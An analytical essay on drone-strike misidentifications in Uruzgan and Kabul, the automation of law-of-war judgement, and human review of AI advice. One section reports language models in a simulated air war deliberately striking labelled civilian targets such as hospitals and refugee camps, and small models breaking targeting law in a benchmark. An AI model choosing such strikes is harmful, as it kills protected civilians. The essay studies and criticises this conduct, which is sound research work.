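Time pressure is the weakest explanation for the strike. The team felt exposed after the gunship left, but McHale praised the captain's patience, and the vehicles spent almost three hours driving west. The captain may have feared that they would circle round to attack, but with the vehicles 21 km away, he could probably have safely kept watching for longer.

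McHale was harshest on the drone crew. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". Brigadier General Robert Otto, who investigated the crew for the Air Force, thought McHale had overstated their importance. Holder also warns against relying on the transcript alone, because it draws attention to the crew and away from the organisation around them. The crew seemed surprised when the decision to attack came. Both generals have a point, because the crew distorted what the captain heard, but he also had a headquarters with the same video and several hours to question the story.

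A person on the ground would have helped only if they were close enough to see into the vehicles. The special forces team was on the ground with Afghans who knew the area. The Afghans said that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and took the vehicles for Taliban reinforcements. Their local knowledge made the mistake more likely. A soldier at a roadside checkpoint would probably have seen women, children and no weapons.

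The screeners found the children but also reported rifles that were not there, and an automated classifier given the same video might have done either. Its main advantage would have been to apply the same standard to children and rifles. But the pilot could have added "possible" to the software's report, as he did to the screeners'. A simpler program that continuously displayed the distance between the vehicles and the troops might have been more useful. That distance roughly tripled in two and a half hours. The crew described this movement as "flanking". The display could not have shown why the vehicles were driving west, but the growing distance would have made it harder to believe that an attack was imminent.

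### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (ISIS-K) attacked the airport, killing 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a team in Qatar, known as a strike cell, was using drones to look for the next attackers.

General Frank McKenzie described the day in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Other intelligence pointed to a particular compound, and as many as six drones were watching it when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The strike cell followed the car until 4:51 p.m., when it backed into a yard about 3 km from the airport. A missile hit it two minutes later.

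The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children. Much of what the strike cell saw had an innocent explanation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* compiles these explanations from press reports and official statements.

| What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | What it was |
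|---|---|---|
| A man at the suspected compound hands over a bag | A link to the airport attack, in which the bomber used a computer bag | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| The car makes two long stops at another compound | Part of a suspicious route | The aid organisation's office |
| Men load containers into the car | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home |
| A man approaches the car in the yard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin |
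| The missile causes a large fireball | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

None of the first four observations was strong evidence. Suppose the strike cell began with a 10 per cent probability that the car carried a bomb, and that each observation was 1.2 times as likely with a bomber as with anyone else. If the observations were independent, the four would roughly double the odds and raise the probability to 19 per cent. If the cell treated each one as three times as likely with a bomber, it would multiply the odds by 81 and put the probability at 90 per cent. Longer observation makes this error worse, because the crew see more ordinary acts they can misread.

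The initial grounds for suspecting the car were also doubtful, because Toyota Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound but was wrongly connected to that house and car. McKenzie had earlier defended the choice of compound by saying that ISIS-K fired rockets from it the next day, though later in the same briefing he said the rockets came from near it. According to Just Security, later reporting suggested that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was.

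### The inspector general's review

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved in the strike. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, concludes that those involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed the mistaken strike on "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

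The limits of the image help explain why the strike cell missed the children. Said found evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before launch, but he thought an observer would have had to be looking for it. He later said two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch. He knew children had died there and had weeks to study the video, so he was much more likely than the cell to notice them. Still, the cell was supposed to check for children, and it reported only two men.

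Some of the information the cell lacked may have existed elsewhere. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts saw signs of children before the strike, but that their warning did not reach the cell in time. The teams supporting the cell could add context only through a secure chat. The cell did not know that the car had stopped at an aid organisation's office, although the United States had been in Kabul for 20 years.

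McKenzie said that the strike "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces lacked the time to study the target's normal routine. Both statements make sense because the cell had watched the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to check the yard for civilians after the car arrived. McKenzie feared that the car could reach the airport in moments, but at 40 km/h the 3 km drive would have taken four and a half minutes. The cell could have waited a little longer and still fired if the car left, but it might then have had to hit a moving car on a street with other people nearby.

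Someone in the yard would have seen the children, and someone at the aid office could have found out who Ahmadi was and what was in the containers. American forces had no one in either place. An agent who approached a real car bomb might have died, which is one reason for using drones.

A classifier might have been better than the strike cell at finding the children, because it can search every frame for small human figures while people concentrate on the car. It could also have missed them, since walls or other objects partly hid some of the figures. The video contained nothing it could have used to identify Ahmadi. It could have correctly labelled the car a white Corolla and so strengthened the false belief. A database of aid offices, checked automatically against every place the car stopped, would have been more useful for identifying him.

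The aftermath also shows how a military can train its software on bad examples. On the day of the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) said it was confident that it had hit the right target and cited "significant secondary explosions". Three days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous", although the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that officials already knew civilians had died. If the military had kept its first account, its records would have listed Ahmadi's car as a bomb, and software trained on those records would have learned to make the same mistake.

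### What changed afterwards

After the Uruzgan strike, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, asked the Air Force to look further into the crew's actions with the aim of changing drone training and operations. Stars and Stripes reports that two junior officers received letters of admonishment. In mid-March, McChrystal also moved to put most special operations troops in the country under his direct control, though it was unclear whether the strike was the reason.

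The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study completed in mid-2010, notes that the new commander in Afghanistan had asked its team to return and assess his wider reforms. But no one seems to have published a comparison of how often drone crews misidentified civilians before and after the changes that followed Uruzgan.

After the Kabul strike, Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during operations, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. He limited these recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he considered ordinary counterterrorism strikes, which build on days of intelligence, to be different. The Uruzgan strike gives some reason to doubt that more time is enough, since four hours of watching made the crew more certain of a false story.

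In December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the decision to hold nobody accountable for the Kabul deaths and asked why earlier reviews had not led to concrete change. The Kabul strike had a lot in common with the one in Uruzgan eleven years earlier, where the crew weakened a report from remote analysts who had seen children. Remote analysts reportedly saw children in Kabul too, but their report arrived too late. Two strikes are too few to show whether such failures had become rarer.

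According to Just Security, Said proposed reducing confirmation bias by appointing a "red team", people whose job is to argue against the current interpretation. But the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* warns that adding analysts may delay a strike when American lives are at risk.

Most of a red team's objections could also be wrong, for the same reason that most alarms are false when threats are rare. If one in 20 planned strikes is mistaken, and the team objects to half of the mistaken strikes and a tenth of the sound ones, about four in five of its objections will be wrong. Commanders might stop listening, even though the team could prevent half of the mistakes.

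The military could test such a procedure on recorded video of people whose identity it has since established. Some crews would first read a report that attackers were using a white Corolla, while others would watch the same footage without reading it. The difference in how often the two groups mistook water containers for explosives would measure how much the report had biased the first group. Repeating the test with a red team would show whether the team reduced that difference, and how often it persuaded crews that a real bomb was harmless.

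## Whether legal and moral judgement can be automated

The inspector general found that the Kabul strike had not broken the law of war, although it killed ten civilians. The legal test is what attackers could reasonably believe at the time and whether they took enough care to check it, so an honest mistake can be lawful. Deciding how much care is enough is a judgement, and several of the rules that protect civilians depend on judgements of this kind.

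### The targeting rules

Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. (The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A bridge is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Its status depends on how people are using it, and may change when a tank column arrives or leaves. Officers often call bridges and power stations "dual-use", but Drinkall (2025) points out in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the law has no such category, and an object either is a military objective or is not. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

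The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no number for either side of the comparison.

The rule of precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The overlooked note at Minab, which identified a building as a school, raises the question of whether planners did everything feasible to verify the target.

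Fighters can also become protected from attack. Nobody may attack a soldier who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, unless he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. His status can change in a second, even if his uniform and position stay the same.

### One strike, part by part

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands beside a block of flats, and a commander expects it to fire at dawn. Analysts estimate that a large bomb would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying it and would kill six civilians on average, while a smaller bomb would have an 80 per cent chance and would kill two on average.

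Those figures are all predictions, as are the claims that the object is a launcher, that it will fire at dawn and that people are asleep in the flats. Investigators can often check such predictions afterwards, and software may eventually make them more accurately than staff officers do.

The smaller bomb would kill an average of 2.5 civilians for each launcher it destroys. Switching to the larger one would add four deaths and raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points, or about 27 deaths for each additional launcher destroyed. A commander can use these figures to compare the two bombs, but not to determine whether even two deaths are excessive. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so two careful commanders could accept every prediction and still disagree about what is excessive.

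A government could decide in advance how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify, and American forces have partly done this. Drinkall, drawing on research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The number determined only who would judge whether the deaths were justified, so a strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck could still be unlawful.

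Suppose that, as the aircraft approaches, a man climbs out of the launcher and raises his hands. A classifier might recognise the gesture, but deciding whether he means to surrender requires predicting his intent, and an enemy who wants to gain time has a reason to fake it. The commander has to decide how long to wait for clearer evidence while the launcher can still fire.

### The bathing soldier

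Some philosophers doubt that anyone could turn such decisions into instructions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, develop this view for "opaque" systems, whose users cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. They draw on Aristotle, for whom a person of good character sees what a situation requires and does it, usually without consulting a rule. Soldiers acquire this practical judgement through training and experience. They use it, among other things, to recognise exceptions to a rule, which further rules cannot always identify.

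Wood and Rebera's main example is the "naked soldier", a kind of case that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. An enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine is a lawful target because he has not surrendered or been wounded, yet many people would hesitate to shoot him. Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system could correctly classify him as an enemy combatant but would not detect the moral question that makes people hesitate. They do not claim that shooting him is wrong. They add that something important can make a person pause even if that person was not looking for it.

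They conclude that practical judgement allows insights that are "not possible, we contend, for AI systems". One reason they give is that if people could codify these abilities, engineers could have coded them into machines, and probably would have.

If practical judgement cannot be codified, a checklist cannot reproduce it, but a system that learns from examples still might. Nobody can write down adequate rules for recognising a face, yet software has learned to do it from examples. The systems that worry Wood and Rebera also learn this way, which is largely why they are opaque.

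A better argument in the same passage is that no one can train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. Training also requires examples with known answers, and people disagree about the right answer in these cases. In his memoir of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves describes looking through a sniper's sight and seeing a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the soldier. A training set that included both men's choices would have two opposite labels for the same scene.

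The story also casts some doubt on the claim that people have a special sensitivity to what matters, because the sergeant could see the same man. Wood and Rebera say that people are, or can become, extremely good at noticing such things, but they offer no test of this claim. At Uruzgan, the camera operator took the passengers' prayers as a sign that they were Taliban.

A classifier whose only outputs are "combatant" and "civilian" cannot indicate hesitation. A language model's response might well include the question of whether to shoot a soldier who is bathing, since its training texts probably include discussions of Walzer's examples. But this could happen only if the description or video it received included the bath. Researchers could show crews and models the same footage, with a detail such as a soldier hanging out his washing, and count how often the detail appeared in each group's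 responses without prompting.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that tired or overloaded commanders use up. They would let a commander hand tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles to an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of judgement before her most important decisions. They add that a commander who delegated only what she had to should finish the day with almost no judgement left. This seems a mistake, because she cannot know in the morning how many hard decisions the day will bring, and would be wise to keep some judgement in reserve.

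In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) argue that officers who habitually defer to software will lose practical wisdom, even though the software may improve accuracy and reduce bias. They call this loss "moral deskilling". Both teach army officers, and they base the argument on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. The argument is plausible, but confirming it would require following officers for years, some with such software and some without.

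### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until an enemy's intentions are clear. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin also thought it could avoid the human habit of fitting new evidence to expectations, which he believed had helped lead the crew of the Vincennes to shoot down Flight 655.

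His evidence about soldiers came from a U.S. Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating someone.

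The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the rules and that this is associated with anger. It is much weaker evidence about robots, because it compared soldiers with an ideal standard rather than with a machine. It also mostly covered insults, blows and damaged property, not unlawful killing.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) starts from human error but argues for human judgement. The essay opens with his Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A machine would not suffer from that kind of exhaustion.

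Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to make robots obey the law. This software compares each proposed attack with written constraints and blocks any attack that violates one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more modest version. Its "legal interlock" blocks engagements outside the mission plan, and the system records who authorised each engagement. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality.

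Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters. This objection is serious for the governor, which can block an attack on a hospital only if its input identifies the building as a hospital. In Kabul, it would have received the description "car bomb" and allowed the missile launch. Sensors and classifiers have improved since Sharkey wrote, but a person's legal status often depends on what they are doing and why, which an image may not show.

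Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for crimes that soldiers commit out of anger or revenge. It is weaker for cases of mistaken identity, because neither the crew of the Vincennes nor the strike cell in Qatar wanted to kill civilians.

A machine without anger would also lack compassion. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between U.S. troops and Vietnamese villagers and helped rescue some of them. Arkin's governor could also stop a robot from carrying out an unlawful order, but whoever controlled the software could remove that constraint from every robot at once.

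### What language models chose to bomb

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when some of their options would be unlawful. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 play out an air war among six unnamed countries. In each game, a single model controlled all six countries, and each country could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as a bridge or railway station, and civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp. Each model played 30 games, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

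| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A game contained up to 252 actions, and a player choosing all of them at random would have hit civilian targets about 42 times. All three models therefore avoided such targets most of the time. But the law does not allow even an occasional strike on a refugee camp, and mistaken identity cannot explain the strikes, because the menu labelled the targets.

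The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 made them in only five of its 30 games, but averaged about five in each of those. LLaMA-3.1 averaged about the same in the 20 games where it made any, so the two models differed mainly in how often a game included civilian strikes. An evaluator who watched Gemini-2.5 play three games would have had a better than even chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

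Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

No people played, so these results do not show that officers would have done better. Half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to bomb something. The labels removed the hardest part of distinction, which is finding out what a building is. The scoring also did not count civilians who might die in strikes on military targets, although proportionality matters in those strikes too.

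*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 136 situations adapted from real conflicts since 1945, which military law experts had annotated. The dilemmas included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading commercial models generally complied with the law, but small models suited to battlefield hardware had violation rates approaching 70 per cent. Models committed fewer violations when they reasoned explicitly before answering. They performed much worse when the researchers compressed them to run on weaker hardware or withheld information.

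The difference between large and small models matters because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the software it carries. Good results from a large model in a data centre would not show that the drone's software is safe.

The two tests are too different to show how much models improved between them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. It found systematic failures, which are another reason for caution.

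Li and colleagues measure the share of legal constraints that a model respects. This works well for a clear case, such as a strike on a working hospital. For the launcher beside the flats, the score would depend on which lawyers annotated the case, much as a battle plan's score depends on who grades it.

### Judging well and answering for the decision

Higher scores would strengthen the claim that machines can judge as well as people, but they would not settle the moral and legal question of whether a person must answer for the decision. Wood and Rebera accept that a machine may do some tasks more reliably than a person, but argue that it can never take over the responsibility for them. Similarly, Drinkall notes that an officer who approves a language model's plan can violate the law of war, but the model itself cannot.

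The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons might leave nobody to blame. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander could not predict what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. One reply is to make the commander who sends the weapon responsible in advance, as a captain is for a ship. This is fair only if the commander knows how the weapon is likely to behave, can limit where and when it operates, and is free not to use it.

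A human decision at the last moment may be a poor substitute for those conditions. The Patriot crew who approved the launch against the British Tornado had little information except the software's label. Human decision-making does not guarantee accountability either. People made the decisions in Kabul, and the military held nobody accountable.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. On this view, something that cannot understand the value of a life should not decide to end one, however accurate it is. Defenders of such weapons reply that landmines also lack this understanding, and that civilians would prefer the weapon less likely to kill them by mistake. But many countries have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because these mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The dignity argument is strongest against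 weapons that select people as targets and very weak against those that shoot down missiles.

Suppose software would mistakenly kill six civilians in a campaign and human crews would mistakenly kill ten. Anyone who opposed the software because people judge better should change their mind. Anyone who thinks a person must make each decision could still oppose it, but would have to accept four more civilian deaths. A military could also use the software and make a named commander answer for the results, which would satisfy the demand that someone be responsible but not the objection about dignity.

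### The American directive and the UN talks

American policy requires human judgement without claiming that it is more accurate than automated judgement. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". According to the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person need not control each shot. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

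The demand for speed is putting pressure on that policy. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order that month to update the directive within 90 days followed a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the revised doctrine, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

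The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter because it described current practice, while the chapter is about the future. If the chapter becomes practice, commanders will increasingly have to exercise their judgement before the attack, through the limits set for the machine.

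Countries have not agreed on how much human judgement to require. A review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

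Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, had supported a call for negotiations.

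The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first kind is unpredictable weapons, and engineers might avoid that ban by making their weapons more predictable. The second is weapons that directly target people, which would be banned however accurate they became.

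## How people use and misuse machine advice

Most plans for keeping human judgement in attacks rely on a human reviewer who approves or rejects what software recommends. Reviewers can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

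An officer who is determined never to accept bad advice from the software will probably reject some good advice too, and trying to avoid the second mistake can lead to the first. Whether review helps therefore depends on how often the reviewer makes each mistake and how often the software is right.

### When review improves on the machine

Suppose there are only two possible answers, hostile or harmless, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Let m be the share of the machine's recommendations that are right, a the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts, and r the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects. Accuracy after review is:

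m(1 − r) + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than he or she introduces:

(1 − m)(1 − a) > m × r

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, it gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers in every 1,000. A reviewer who accepts 20 per cent of the wrong answers corrects the other 80. If the reviewer also replaces 5 per cent of the right answers with wrong ones, that adds 45 errors, and overall accuracy rises to 93.5 per cent. At 15 per cent, the reviewer adds 135 errors and accuracy falls to 84.5 per cent, worse than the software alone. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer rejects less than about 9 per cent of the right answers.

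The condition gets harder to meet as the software becomes more accurate. If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of that machine's mistakes would meet the condition only by rejecting no more than about eight of every thousand right answers.

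Review is harder still when there are more than two options, because a reviewer who correctly rejects "bomber" may then choose "fighter" when the aircraft is an airliner. If the reviewer finds the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the break-even point in the 90 per cent example falls from about 9 to about 4 per cent.

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Under the peacetime weights, a reviewer who can only stop attacks may lower accuracy but still reduce total harm.

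### How readily people follow advice

Some people will follow a machine's advice even when it is random. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

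The participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the rest, they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to offset the useless advice.

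Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to represent real targeting. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random, and they never learned whether their answers were right. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only 55 out of 100 on average, and it is reasonable to listen to a partner when unsure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people trust a machine before they have seen it perform than that they ignore signs of failure.

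In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in training, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

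When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in the subject switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

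The curve is real, but it does not show who relied on the AI too much, because a switch counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Respondents had averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a tested system. The group that switched 16 per cent of the time may have been well calibrated or too stubborn.

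The low percentages can also make people seem more independent than they were. Because the advice was random, it differed from a respondent's first answer only about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, a switching rate of 25 per cent means that people changed their answer in about half of the disagreements, which is close to the rate in Holbrook's experiment.

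People also defer to human advisers. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, although they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or human assistant for three months. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

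An assistant, either a robot or a human, advised cadets to minimise total deaths. Of the 41 cadets with a robot, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. No group answered the questions without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds because someone asked them again. But the nearly equal rates suggest that the cadets were responding to advice in general and were not especially swayed by machines. The changes are also a concern for moral decisions, because a reviewer cannot check the advice against a known answer.

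### The West Point experiment

Military training might make people harder to mislead. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail.

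When the AI gave wrong advice, the predicted rate of switching to that advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of automation bias, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians. These appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which implies about 524 such rounds, close to the paper's count of 516. If the advice was wrong in half of these, the cadets' 20 mistakes were about 8 per cent of the rounds where that mistake was possible, close to the predicted rate.

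Even the higher rates understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to change. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11 per cent of their right answers and civilians about 35 per cent. The cadets' advantage is therefore probably larger than the published figures suggest.

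A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion include respondents whose first answer was already right, and who had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion if the advice was right and the respondent did not switch answers. On that basis, they report aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

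The cadets should have received right advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and in 229 rounds they received it and did not switch their answer. At their practice accuracy, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 59 of the 258 rounds, and even if they had been guessing, in about 129. In many of the 229 cases, and probably most, the cadet must therefore have agreed with the AI from the start. The paper acknowledges that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust, but its comparison of the two biases still treats these cases as rejected advice, so it provides no usable estimate of algorithm aversion in either group.

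The finding on automation bias holds despite this criticism, although its cause is unclear. The cadets had more education in AI than the civilians and were better at recognising the aircraft. They also took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed it. One result suggests that the cadets used advice sensibly. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. Civilians switched at almost the same rate for both advisers, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

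The data also allow a rough estimate of how well such cadets would review a good machine's advice. Assuming the accuracy they showed in practice, their final answers would have been right in about 69 per cent of rounds with wrong advice and 88 per cent of rounds with right advice. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, their overall accuracy would have been about 86 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when they worked alone in practice and 90 per cent for the AI. The estimate depends heavily on the practice scores, and cadets who had seen the AI perform well might have trusted it more.

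### Combinations of people and AI

Experiments in other fields show the same pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

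One group of researchers tested people with and without AI advice on two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people advised by the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people advised by the AI 90 per cent. People judging the reviews rejected more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, while those classifying birds corrected far more of its answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

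The averages fit that explanation. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. If this holds for military tasks, human review will do least for accuracy where the software outperforms the reviewers.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from fixed options, human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combinations did 0.19 better, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI help may therefore be more useful for drafting a course of action, which is a creative task, than for approving a target, which is a choice from fixed options.

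Better software has not yet removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made errors, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

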